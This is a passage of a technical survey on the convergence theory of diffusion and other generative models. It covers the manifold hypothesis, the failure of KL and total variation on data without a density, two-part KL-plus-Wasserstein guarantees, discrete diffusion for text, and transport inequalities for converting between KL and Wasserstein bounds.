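The low-level controller can matter as much as the model. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose controller turns each desired position into a force. In a simple one-joint model, the same random action errors cause larger position errors when the controller is stiffer and smaller ones when it has more damping. The bound on the failure probability depends on both this amplification and the validation loss, so the controller setting with the lowest validation loss is not necessarily the safest.

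## When the data have no density

In the last section, Block and colleagues avoided assuming a small total-variation error because a robot expert's actions tend to lie on low-dimensional surfaces. Many researchers believe the same of images, sounds and molecules. According to this manifold hypothesis, data with d coordinates lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, whose dimension k, called the intrinsic dimension of the data, is much smaller than d. A curve has k = 1 and a crumpled sheet of paper has k = 2, whatever the dimension of the space around them.

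Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) collect the evidence for the manifold hypothesis in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Random pixel values almost never form a natural image, yet slightly deforming a natural image gives another one. Direct estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. In *Linear Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Potaptchik, Azangulov and Deligiannidis (2024) cite an estimate of about 50 dimensions for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with about 150,000 pixel values per image. The hypothesis need not hold exactly. The intrinsic dimension may vary across the data, and the data may only cluster around a surface.

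A surface with k < d has no volume, so a distribution on it has no density in the surrounding space, and the density formula for KL does not apply.

### A line in the plane

Suppose the data distribution P is uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the model distribution Q matches the first coordinate exactly but adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the second. The segment has no area, so Q gives it probability 0, while P gives it probability 1. The total variation between P and Q is therefore 1.

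KL(P‖Q) is infinite by definition whenever Q gives probability 0 to an event that has positive probability under P. Forward KL is infinite here because all the data lie on the segment, to which the model gives probability 0. Reverse KL is infinite because the model gives positive probability to the rest of the plane, where there are no data. Both are infinite for any positive σ, but the Wasserstein distance shrinks with σ. Pairing each output with the point directly above or below it on the line gives W2 = σ, and no coupling does better because all the data lie on the line. At σ = 0.000001, W2 is a millionth, while KL is still infinite in both directions and total variation is still 1.

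Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give the general version, in which they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of data on a manifold. As σ shrinks, the noisy distribution approaches the data distribution, and the W2 distance between them is at most σ√d. But KL is infinite for every positive σ and zero only at σ = 0, so a training method that relied on it would get no signal that the model was improving.

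Real data may have a small thickness, which makes KL finite but still very large. If the data in the plane have a Gaussian spread of τ around the line, the forward KL is

$$\log\frac{\sigma}{\tau}-\frac12+\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 0.001 and τ = 0.000001, the KL for one thin direction is 6.4 nats. For images with 3,000 such directions, the KL would be about 19,000 nats, even though no pixel value is off by more than a few thousandths.

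De Bortoli (2022) applied this to diffusion models in *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*. A diffusion sampler that ends by adding Gaussian noise spreads its outputs over the whole space, so if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, any bound on the sampler's KL or total variation from P itself is vacuous. The same is true if P is the training set, because it is a finite set of points.

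De Bortoli instead proved the first W1 bound for diffusion models, assuming only that the data lie in a bounded region. In this bound, stopping at time δ multiplies the errors from the score, the steps and the starting noise by $e^{\kappa/\delta}$, where κ grows with the squared diameter of the data. For data of diameter 1 and the simplest noise schedule, κ is 1. Reducing the blur term √δ to 0.03 would then require a relative score error below 10⁻⁴⁹⁰. The W2 bound for bounded data by Beyler and Bach has a similar exponential factor. *Wasserstein Bounds for generative diffusion models with Gaussian tail targets* (Wang and Wang, 2025) compares published results, and the step counts for bounded data are exponential for both W1 and W2. De Bortoli obtains polynomial factors under an extra condition on how quickly the score changes from point to point, but in general these direct Wasserstein bounds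 are far too weak to use.

### What likelihood training learns

The log loss of a model can be finite on such data even though its KL is infinite. In the line example, the model's density at a data point (x, 0) is the density q₁(x) along the line times the peak height of the Gaussian across it, so the log loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\log q_1(x)+\log\sigma+\tfrac12\log(2\pi).$$

Every tenfold reduction of σ lowers the log loss by 2.3 nats, whatever q₁ is. Suppose one model correctly spreads its outputs evenly along the segment, while another puts 99% of them in the left half. This mistake raises the second model's log loss by 1.61 nats, but if its σ is ten times smaller, its log loss is still 0.69 nats lower than the first model's. Log loss on test data also favors the second model, because the test data lie on the same line.

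Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting. For essentially any distribution on the manifold, whether or not it matches the data's, there is a sequence of models whose samples approach that distribution while their densities grow without limit at every point of the manifold. Likelihood training therefore pushes a model to find the manifold but does little to make it match how the data are distributed there. The spikes on integer pixel values in the second section are the extreme case, where the manifold is a set of isolated points.

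Adding a penalty to the likelihood does not solve the problem. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if a sequence of models with densities converges to the right distribution, the densities must grow without limit near the manifold and come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else. A model with a density therefore cannot be both accurate and numerically stable. They recommend judging these models by their samples rather than by test likelihood.

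One way out is to reduce the dimension first. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses each item to a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the item from them. A second model then learns the distribution of the compressed items, which can have a density if the number of coordinates matches the intrinsic dimension. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality gives

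$$W_2(P,Q)\le \text{root mean squared reconstruction error}+L\cdot W_2(\text{compressed data},\ \text{compressed model}).$$

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues similarly show that these two-step models, which include the latent diffusion models behind many image generators, approximately minimise an upper bound on a Wasserstein distance. But if the decoder's surface misses the true one even slightly, the KL between data and outputs is again infinite.

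### Two bounds joined by a blurred target

KL theorems for diffusion models avoid the problem by bounding KL($P_\delta$‖Q), where $P_\delta$ is the blurred distribution from the first section, which has a smooth density even if P does not. A separate argument bounds W2(P, $P_\delta$) by √(dδ), plus a small extra term if the noising process also shrinks the data.

Wu and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Kullback-Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models*, illustrate why a little blur is enough with data concentrated at a single point. Their KL proof needs the average squared length of the score, added up over all noise levels. For a single point and noise of variance t, this average is d/t. Its integral from δ to T is d log(T/δ), which is infinite at δ = 0 but grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. In the theorem by Benton and colleagues from the first section, the step count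 grows like log²(1/δ). Reducing δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ thus requires four times as many steps but makes the blur a hundred times smaller. (Not all constants are this mild. In Wu and Zhang's own theorem, the constant for the finite steps grows polynomially in 1/δ.)

The main theorem in *Sublinear iterations can suffice even for DDPMs* (Zhang, Boffi and colleagues, 2025) has this two-part form. The sampler's output is within ε² in KL of some distribution that is within ε of the data in W2. About √d/ε steps are enough if the slope of the learned score stays below a limit that rises as the noise decreases.

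To see what a user can conclude, take any event E and let $E^r$ again contain all points within distance r of it. Pinsker's inequality covers the step from Q to $P_\delta$, and pairing each data item with its noised copy covers the step from $P_\delta$ to P:

$$Q(E)\le P(E^r)+\Pr\big(\sqrt\delta\,\|Z\|>r\big)+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_\delta\|Q)/2}.$$

Suppose the data are images with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, δ is 10⁻⁶ and the KL is 0.0002 nats. The noise has a length of about 0.055 and exceeds 0.061 less than once in a million draws. The model's probability for any event is therefore at most about one percentage point higher than the probability that a real image comes within 0.061 (0.0011 per pixel value) of that event. If a function has slope at most L and values between a and b, its average over the model's outputs differs from its average over the real data by at most L√(dδ) + (b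 − a)√(KL/2).

The two parts do not add up to a KL bound between P and Q, so they do not limit the length of a code for the original data. They also do not limit the average of an unbounded function, or how well a test can distinguish P from Q using details finer than √δ. Wu and Zhang combine their two bounds by the triangle inequality, but the result still contains W2($P_\delta$, Q). A small KL controls this distance only under a further condition, for example on the tails, which the next section discusses.

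### Distances that accept both parts

A single number for the whole gap between P and Q must come from a distance that is small whenever either W1 or total variation is small. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions*, use the bounded-Lipschitz distance,

$$D_{\mathrm{BL}}(P,Q)=\sup\big\{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f:\ |f|\le 1,\ f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}\big\}.$$

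The slope condition makes it at most W1, and the range condition makes it at most twice the total variation. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$D_{\mathrm{BL}}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{d\,\delta}+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\delta\|Q)} .$$

The Fortet–Mourier distance of order 2 works with couplings instead. It is defined like W2 except that the squared distance within a pair never counts for more than 1:

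$$W_{2,\mathrm{FM}}^2(P,Q)=\inf\,\mathbb{E}\min\{\|X-Y\|^2,1\}.$$

This distance is at most W2 and at most the square root of the total variation. For the images above, the two-part guarantee then gives the following bounds:

| Distance between P and Q | Bound from the two parts |
|---|---|
| KL, either direction | none (infinite if the data have no density) |
| Total variation | none below 1 if the data have no density |
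| Bounded-Lipschitz | 0.055 + 0.02 = 0.075 |
| Fortet–Mourier of order 2 | 0.055 + 0.10 = 0.155 |
| W1 and W2 | none without a further condition |

Each combined distance has the weaknesses of both its parts, so it bounds neither the error in a mean nor the error in the probability of an event. When the two bounds are available separately, it is better not to combine them.

In *Diffusion Flow Matching*, Gentiloni Silveri, Durmus and Conforti (2026) use the Fortet–Mourier distance for a sampler that connects noise and data by random paths. With δ of order ε²/d, they state a squared distance of order ε². This requires a constant step size of order ε¹⁰/d⁷, but a better schedule of step sizes allows ε²/d³ up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, these are 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁵, leaving out constants. The conversion from KL in such results is worth checking, because a bound on KL generally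 bounds the distance only through its square root. For a fair coin and one that shows heads 51% of the time, with outcomes one unit apart, the KL is 0.0002 nats but the Fortet–Mourier distance is 0.01.

### Steps that grow with the intrinsic dimension

Low-dimensional data make KL infinite at zero noise, but they also make sampling easier, provided the sampler adds the right amount of noise. In a coordinate where the data are always 0, the noisy data at noise level t are Gaussian with variance t and score −x/t. The diffusion step from the first section, which lowers the noise level by h, leaves this coordinate with variance t − h + h²/t instead of t − h. With h = t/10, the KL is only 0.00003 nats per coordinate, but over 150,000 such coordinates it adds up to 4.6 nats in a single step.

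A small change removes this error:

$$x\leftarrow x+h\,\hat g_t(x)+\sqrt{h\,\tfrac{t-h}{t}}\;\xi .$$

The variance is now exactly t − h. During each step, this sampler holds fixed its guess of the clean item instead of the score. In the empty directions the guess is 0 at every noise level, so holding it fixed causes no error there. Potaptchik and colleagues use the same correction for a process that also shrinks the data. They identify it as the update rule of DDPM, the original denoising diffusion sampler, and say that common implementations need a one-line change. According to earlier work they cite, no other choice of coefficients makes the step count independent of d.

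Wainwright (2026), in *Denoising growth complexity*, gives a short formula for the remaining error. Let e(t) be the mean squared error of the best guess of a clean item from its noised version. With exact scores and noise levels $T=t_0>t_1>\dots>t_N=\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\delta\|Q)\le \text{starting error}+\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\Big(\frac{t_j}{t_{j+1}}-1\Big)\cdot\frac12\int_{t_{j+1}}^{t_j}\frac{e'(t)}{t}\,dt .$$

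An inexact score adds one more term. On a nearly flat k-dimensional surface, noise of variance t obscures the position of an item in only k directions, so e(t) is about kt. If every step divides the noise level by the same factor, the sum is then about

$$\frac{k\,\log^2(T/\delta)}{2N}.$$

The number of steps needed to reach a given KL therefore grows in proportion to k. With 1,000 steps and T/δ = 10⁶, the sum is about 4.8 nats for k = 50 and about 14,000 nats for k = 150,000. Potaptchik and colleagues suggest that this scaling helps explain why diffusion models produce crisp images in fewer than 1,000 steps. The scaling does explain why the number of pixels matters so little, but 4.8 nats is still too large for Pinsker's inequality to be informative.

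Researchers proved the linear growth in stages. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the first result of this kind, from 2024, had an error of order k²/√N after N steps, and a later one improved this to k/N in total variation. Potaptchik and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed for a given KL error grows at most linearly in k, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the data lie on a smooth, bounded manifold and that their density on it is neither too high nor too low. They also show that no better dependence on k is possible, because KL errors add up when the data consist of k independent copies of a one-dimensional distribution, padded with zeros. Wainwright's bound also covers data that lie only near a low-dimensional set, and its terms can be estimated from data and used to choose the step sizes.

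Chen, Chewi and colleagues change the algorithm so that the number of steps grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy. Their sampler proposes the usual Gaussian step, then accepts or rejects it at random. The right acceptance probability depends on a ratio of densities, which a diffusion model does not supply. But the log of this ratio is an integral of scores, so scores at randomly chosen points along a path give unbiased estimates of it. The sampler combines a random number of these estimates so that it accepts with the right probability on average. For any data with a finite second moment, about k log³(1/ε) score evaluations, ignoring other logarithmic terms, bring the bounded-Lipschitz distance between the sampler's output and P itself below ε plus a multiple of the score error.

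Mirafzali and Marinescu report that, for flow samplers, such results also require the derivatives of the learned score to be accurate, in addition to its values. They list as an open problem whether a weaker condition would be enough.

Much of the work on intrinsic dimension in Wasserstein distance concerns the number of training items rather than the number of steps. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) and *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) prove learning rates that depend on k instead of d.

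A final denoising step can also tighten the Wasserstein half of a two-part guarantee. The bound √(dδ) contains the full dimension d because the blur pushes items off the surface in every direction. The denoising step pulls them back by replacing the output with the network's estimate of the clean item. Pairing each data item with the estimate made from its noised copy bounds the W2 gap by the root mean squared denoising error, which is about √(kδ) for an accurate network. For d = 150,000, k = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this lowers the bound from 0.39 to about 0.007. The extra step cannot increase the KL part, by the data-processing inequality.

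### Text and other discrete data

Text has a finite number of possible tokens at each position, so probabilities replace densities. For texts of limited length, forward KL is finite if the model gives a positive probability to every text that occurs in the data. Language models normally do, because their last layer turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Many text generators then discard the least likely tokens at each step, which can make the forward KL of the actual outputs infinite even if the underlying model has an excellent log loss.

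Discrete diffusion models corrupt text by replacing tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens, and learn to reverse the process. For a version that flips individual bits, *Bit-Level Discrete Diffusion with Markov Probabilistic Models* (2025) bounds KL(P‖Q), with the data distribution itself as the target, by

$$e^{-T}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|\gamma)+\tau\beta(P)+\varepsilon T .$$

Here γ is the uniform distribution over bit strings, τ is the step size, β(P) is a constant that depends on the data, and ε is the error of the learned network. An image of 3,072 pixel values has 24,576 bits, so KL(P‖γ) is at most about 17,000 nats. Setting T = 15 then reduces the first term to about 0.005 or less.

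Early stopping is also less of a problem here. If it leaves each of 1,000 tokens corrupted with probability one in a million, the probability that a text changes is at most 0.001, and so is the total variation between P and its corrupted version. In the plane, any amount of noise made this distance 1. Both parts of a guarantee can therefore be stated in total variation, and the triangle inequality combines them into a total variation bound between P and Q.

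A counterpart of intrinsic dimension also exists for text. Dmitriev, Huang and Wei (2026), in *Provably adaptive sampling with uniform and remasking discrete diffusion models*, study samplers that update all positions in parallel. The number of steps they need for a given KL error grows with the dual total correlation of the data,

$$\mathrm{DTC}(X)=H(X)-\sum_i H(X_i\mid X_{-i}),$$

where H is entropy and $X_{-i}$ denotes all tokens except the i-th. If the data are either all zeros or all ones with equal probability, this is log 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the string. If the tokens are independent, it is zero, because a sampler can then choose them all at once without error. The entropy of independent tokens can be very high, so the quantity measures dependence between positions rather than variety. Dmitriev and colleagues prove their result for corruption by random tokens and for a variant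 of masking that lets the sampler revise earlier choices. An earlier analysis of a standard sampler for random-token corruption had found that its step count grows with the length of the text. The new result shows that the sampler, not the type of corruption, was responsible.

Wasserstein distance needs a distance between texts, and no choice is obviously right. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Suppose a model matches the data distribution exactly, except that in half of its 1,000-token texts it inserts a space token at the start, where real texts never have one, and drops the last token. Forward KL is 0.69 nats and total variation is 0.5. W1 is at most 1 under edit distance but several hundred under Hamming distance, because the insertion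 shifts every later token. Neither distance reflects meaning. For example, adding "not" to a medical instruction can reverse its meaning but counts as only one edit.

The choice also affects the constants in the theorems. *Vocabulary-size-independent Convergence of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds several distances by the same total error times a constant. For strings of length d, this constant is 1 for the bounded-Lipschitz distance and d/2 for W1 with Hamming distance. The factor d appears because two strings can differ in up to d positions, so W1 is at most d times the total variation.

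### Pixels with 256 levels

Digital images have no density because their pixel values are integers, as Wu and Zhang note, yet most image models are continuous. Adding the uniform noise from the second section gives the data a density, and rounding down recovers the original images exactly. By the data-processing inequality, any bound on the KL between the noisy images and a continuous model therefore also bounds the KL between the original images and the model's outputs rounded down.

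Gaussian blur from early stopping works almost as well if it is small enough. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, and rounding to the nearest level recovers the original unless the noise exceeds half that distance. At δ = 10⁻⁷, this happens to any of the 3,072 values in only about two images per million. Rounding the model's outputs then turns the two-part guarantee into

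$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\ \text{rounded }Q)\le 0.000002+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_\delta\|Q)/2},$$

with no Wasserstein term. At δ = 10⁻⁶, by contrast, about 5% of the pixel values in every image would round to the wrong level, and the Wasserstein term is still needed.

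## Turning one guarantee into the other

A user may need accurate averages but find only a KL theorem for a sampler, or need accurate event probabilities but find only a Wasserstein theorem. Converting a KL bound into a Wasserstein bound requires some limit on how far apart the points of the two distributions can lie, and converting in the other direction requires added noise. For any two distributions A and B, the reference in KL(A‖B) is B, and most conversions put their conditions on it.

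### Bounded data

The conversion on bounded data starts with Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). To prove it, take the event on which A and B disagree most, and let p and q be its probabilities under A and B. The two-outcome inequality used for rare events then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)\ \ge\ p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With q fixed, the right-hand side and its slope in p are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative, 1/p + 1/(1 − p), is at least 4. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2(p − q)², which is 2·TV².

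Total variation is also the smallest possible fraction of mismatched pairs in a coupling. If both distributions lie in a set of diameter Δ, a mismatched pair is at most Δ apart and all other pairs coincide, which gives

$$W_1\le\Delta\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le\Delta\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},\qquad W_2^2\le\Delta^2\cdot\mathrm{TV},\qquad W_2\le\Delta\,(\mathrm{KL}/2)^{1/4}.$$

With a KL of 0.02 nats, total variation is at most 0.1. On data of diameter 10, W1 is then at most 1 and W2 at most 3.2. These bounds are nearly exact for some distributions. Suppose the data take the values 0 and 10 with equal probability and the model gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%. The forward KL is 0.0204 nats, W1 is 1 and W2 is 3.16. W2 can therefore scale as the fourth root of the KL, so halving the bound on W2 requires a KL 16 times smaller.

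A sampler may produce points outside the region that contains the data. Arsenyan and colleagues note that this can be remedied by projecting each output onto a ball that contains the data. Like clipping, this projection cannot increase the total variation distance. The user must know the ball's radius, and the resulting Wasserstein bound applies only to the projected outputs.

Nearly the same conversion works for unbounded data with Gaussian-like tails. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) truncates the sampler's output at a radius that grows like √log(1/η), where η is the total variation distance. W2² is then at most of order η(1 + log(1/η)), plus a term for early stopping. The tails therefore add only a logarithmic factor to the bound, although the constant depends on the dimension.

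### Transport inequalities

For some references, W2 shrinks like the square root of KL instead of the fourth root. The standard case is Talagrand's inequality, which holds for a Gaussian reference with standard deviation s in every coordinate:

$$W_2(A,B)\le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)} .$$

At a KL of 0.02 and s = 1, the bound is 0.2. The bounded-data rule gave a much larger bound, 3.2, for a diameter of 10, even though a standard one-dimensional Gaussian has nearly all its probability in an interval of that length, from −5 to 5. Talagrand's inequality is exact when A is a shifted copy of B, which follows from the formulas for two Gaussians of equal width.

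Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, reproduce Talagrand's short proof for one dimension. Let X follow the standard Gaussian B, and let T be the increasing function for which T(X) follows A. On a line, pairing X with T(X) is the cheapest coupling for W2. The change-of-variables formula expresses the density of A through T and its slope T′, and an integration by parts then gives

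$$\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(T(X)-X)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[T'(X)-1-\log T'(X)\big].$$

The first term is W2²/2. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if T shifts every point by the same amount. Applying the argument one coordinate at a time extends the inequality to any dimension with the same constant.

A larger class of references satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. B has this property with constant C if, for every A with a smooth density,

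$$\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)\le\frac C2\,\mathbb{E}_A\|\nabla\log a-\nabla\log b\|^2,$$

where a and b are the densities. In words, a distribution whose score is close to that of B must also be close to B in KL. A Gaussian has C = s². More generally, C is 1/κ if −log b curves upwards by at least κ > 0 in every direction. Otto and Villani proved that a log-Sobolev inequality implies

$$W_2(A,B)\le\sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)} .$$

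They start from A and run a diffusion that settles at B. Let F be the mean squared difference between the scores of the current distribution and B. The KL to B falls at rate F, while the distribution moves at a speed of at most √F in W2. By the log-Sobolev inequality, the distribution moves at most √(2C) for each unit that √KL decreases. Adding this up along the path from A to B gives the result.

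Chewi, Eichinger and Pooladian (2026), in *Near-Lipschitz stability of the Kim-Milman flow map*, prove a stronger version under a somewhat stronger condition on B. They start two ideal flow samplers, one for A and one for B, from the same noise. The root mean squared distance between the two outputs satisfies a bound of the same form, even though this pairing may not minimize that distance.

The constant C can be very large. Suppose the log density of B is that of a standard Gaussian plus a smooth term with slope at most ℓ. The estimates that Chewi and colleagues collect then give C = e^(ℓ² + 4ℓ). For ℓ = 1, C is 148, and a KL of 0.02 guarantees only that W2 is at most 2.4. For ℓ = 2, the same KL guarantees only that W2 is at most 81.

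Light tails alone do not guarantee a square-root bound on W2. If the reference now gives the values 0 and 10 equal probability, and A moves a small probability η from one value to the other, the KL is about 2η² but W2² is 100η. Bolley and Villani (2005), in *Weighted Csiszár-Kullback-Pinsker inequalities and applications to transportation inequalities*, explain that the W2 inequality usually fails at small KL, often because of gaps in the reference rather than its tails. Data in well-separated clusters are a typical case. According to Bobkov and Duggal (2025), in *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers*, the references that satisfy the inequality have not yet been fully described.

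For W1, light tails are enough. If every function with slope at most 1 is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under B, the Donsker–Varadhan bound applies to all of them at once, and Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns it into W1 ≤ σ√(2KL(A‖B)). Such a σ exists exactly when the average of $e^{c\|x\|^2}$ under B is finite for some positive c. Gozlan and Léonard give an explicit constant:

$$W_1(A,B)\le\frac1\lambda\sqrt{1+2\log M}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)},\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda^2\|X-X'\|^2/2},$$

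where X and X′ are independent samples of B, and λ is any positive number for which M is finite. For a standard Gaussian, the best possible factor in front of √(2KL) is 1. This formula gives 2.5 in one dimension and 79 in 3,072 dimensions, so a bound that uses only the tails can lose a lot on images.

Bolley and Villani also obtain a W2 bound from the tails alone. Leaving the probability that A and B share in place and moving only the surplus gives

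$$W_2^2\le 2\int\|x\|^2\,|a(x)-b(x)|\,dx .$$

The integral resembles total variation, but differences far from the origin count for more. Bolley and Villani bound it with a weighted form of Pinsker's inequality. For any nonnegative weight w,

$$\int w\,|a-b|\,dx\le\Big(\tfrac32+\log\mathbb{E}_B\,e^{2w}\Big)\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)}+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)\Big).$$

The weight can grow only as fast as the tails of the reference allow. Choosing w proportional to ‖x‖² gives a bound on W2 with both a square root and a fourth root of KL:

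| Condition | Bound on W2 | Value at KL = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both distributions in a set of diameter Δ | Δ(KL/2)^(1/4) | 3.2 for Δ = 10 |
| Gaussian reference with standard deviation s | s√(2KL) | 0.2 for s = 1 |
| Reference with log-Sobolev constant C | √(2C·KL) | 2.4 for C = 148 |
| Finite average of e^(c‖x‖²) under the reference | K(√KL + KL^(1/4)), with K depending on the reference | 1.9 for a standard Gaussian in one dimension |

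If the reference has heavier tails, a Rényi divergence can take the place of KL. Bobkov and Duggal show that finite moments are then enough. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the weighted integral gives

$$W_2(A,B)\le\sqrt2\;\big(\mathbb{E}_B\|X\|^4\big)^{1/4}\big(e^{D_2(A\|B)}-1\big)^{1/4}.$$

This bound is 0.70 for a Rényi divergence of 0.02 and a reference with the same fourth moment as a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. But few sampler theorems bound a Rényi divergence.

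### Which distribution needs the light tails

As with the averages of unbounded functions, a transport inequality needs light tails in the second argument of the KL. KL theorems for diffusion samplers, such as the one by Gentiloni Silveri and colleagues, usually bound forward KL, where the second argument is the model. The model's outputs must therefore have the right tails or shape, however well behaved the data are. Otherwise W2 can grow while forward KL shrinks, as with the contaminated exponential distribution.

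The order of the two arguments in a paper's KL bound is not always a reliable guide to the direction of the divergence. Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, state a KL bound with the model as the first argument, but the score error in the bound is an average over the noised data, as in a bound on forward KL. A bound on reverse KL would average the error over the states that the sampler visits.

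Someone with a forward KL bound can deal with the model's tails in two ways. One is to project the final outputs, as above, and accept the fourth root. The other is to use the corrected diffusion sampler that holds its guess of the clean item fixed during each step, and to limit every guess to a ball of radius R around the origin that contains the data. Each output is then at most √δ‖Z‖ away from the ball, where δ is the final noise level and Z is a standard Gaussian, so the outputs have Gaussian tails whatever the network has learned. Limiting the guesses cannot increase the score error, because the correct guess is an average of data items and so also lies in the ball. This restriction permits the tail-based bounds on W1 and W2 but doesn't establish a log-Sobolev inequality for Q.

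### From Wasserstein distance to KL

No function of the Wasserstein distance alone can bound KL. For the line in the plane, KL stayed infinite however small W2 became. No such bound exists even for smooth densities, as the rapidly oscillating density 1 + sin(2πnx) from the first section shows.

Gaussian noise removes such fine differences. Add independent noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate of both distributions, and write $A*\gamma_s$ and $B*\gamma_s$ for the results. Then

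$$\mathrm{KL}(A*\gamma_s\,\|\,B*\gamma_s)\le\frac{W_2^2(A,B)}{2s^2}.$$

To prove this, let (X, Y) be a pair drawn from the optimal coupling for W2. Given the pair, the noisy versions of X and Y are Gaussians of equal width, and their KL is ‖X − Y‖²/(2s²). By the chain rule, the KL between the joint distributions of the pair and the noisy point is the average of this, W2²/(2s²). Dropping the pair cannot increase the KL, by the data-processing inequality, so the KL between the noisy distributions is at most W2²/(2s²). *Shifted Composition I* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2023) states the principle for general random procedures and derives it from the joint convexity of KL. The bound requires no condition on tails or densities and holds in both directions of KL.

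The bound is exact when A and B are single points, because their noisy versions are the two Gaussians of equal width from the first section. In the oscillating example with n = 1,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 shrinks the ripples to less than a hundred-millionth of their original height.

The noising process that also shrinks the data, by the factor $e^{-t}$, shrinks W2 by the same factor. The inequality becomes

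$$\mathrm{KL}(A_t\|B_t)\le\frac{W_2^2(A,B)}{2(e^{2t}-1)},$$

the form that Chewi and colleagues use. For a W2 of 0.1, the bound is 0.25 nats at t = 0.01 and 0.0008 nats at t = 1.

This inequality also bounds a sampler's starting error when the data have no density. In that case the starting term $e^{-2T}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|\gamma)$ is infinite, where γ is the standard Gaussian, which the process leaves unchanged. Suppose each image has 3,072 values and the average squared length is at most 3,072. Pairing images with independent noise from γ then gives W2²(P, γ) ≤ 6,144, so the KL between the noised data and pure noise is at most 0.14 nats at T = 5 and 0.003 nats at T = 7.

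Improving a finished Wasserstein guarantee by smoothing takes a lot of noise in high dimensions. Suppose a flow sampler for these images has an error of 0.01 per pixel value, so that W2 is 0.55. To guarantee a KL of 0.02 nats, the noise level s must be five times W2, or 2.8 for every pixel value. If the values range from 0 to 1, that much noise hides the picture completely. The bound requires this much because it allows for the whole error lying in a single direction, and only noise comparable to the full W2 distance could hide such an error. Even with less noise, the KL bound applies only to the blurred distributions and belongs in a two-part guarantee.

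A diffusion sampler already adds noise at every step, and Altschuler and Chewi show how to use all of it. Take two runs of the same sampler whose starting distributions are 0.1 apart in W2, and let each step add noise of variance 0.0001. Using the noise from only one step gives a KL bound of 50 nats, which is too large to be useful. Altschuler and Chewi instead introduce an auxiliary run that starts at one run and gradually moves to the other. If the steps themselves don't increase distances, closing a hundredth of the gap in each of 100 steps adds 0.005 nats per step to the bound, or 0.5 nats in total. This total equals W2² divided by twice the total noise variance.

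*Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels* (2015) shows that, after Gaussian smoothing, entropy and KL change by at most a fixed multiple of W2 if the points' average squared length is bounded. This is because the slope of a smoothed log density grows at most linearly with distance from the origin, so moving a point a little changes its log density only a little.

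Knowledge of the scores can sometimes replace the noise. If B is log-concave, the HWI inequality in Gozlan and Léonard's survey gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)\le W_2(A,B)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_A\|\nabla\log a-\nabla\log b\|^2} .$$

In the oscillating example, with the uniform distribution as B, the second factor is 2πn. It grows as fast as W1 shrinks, and W2 is at least W1, so the bound never falls below 1 nat. This route is of limited use because a W2 theorem for a sampler rarely gives any information about the score of the sampler's actual output distribution.

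### What conversion costs a sampler

Suppose a user wants W2 ≤ ε on data in a ball of radius R and has a theorem in total variation. Since W2² is at most (2R)²·TV, the theorem must deliver a total variation of order ε²/R². (Arsenyan and colleagues print the bounded-data inequality for W2 instead of W2², but they use the correct requirement.)

For images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, the diameter is √3072, or about 55. An error of 0.01 per pixel value corresponds to a W2 of 0.55, a hundredth of the diameter, so total variation must be at most 0.0001. Guaranteeing this through Pinsker's inequality requires a KL of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem by Benton and colleagues then requires d/KL steps, or about 10¹¹, while the direct theorem by Arsenyan and colleagues requires √d/ε, or about 100.

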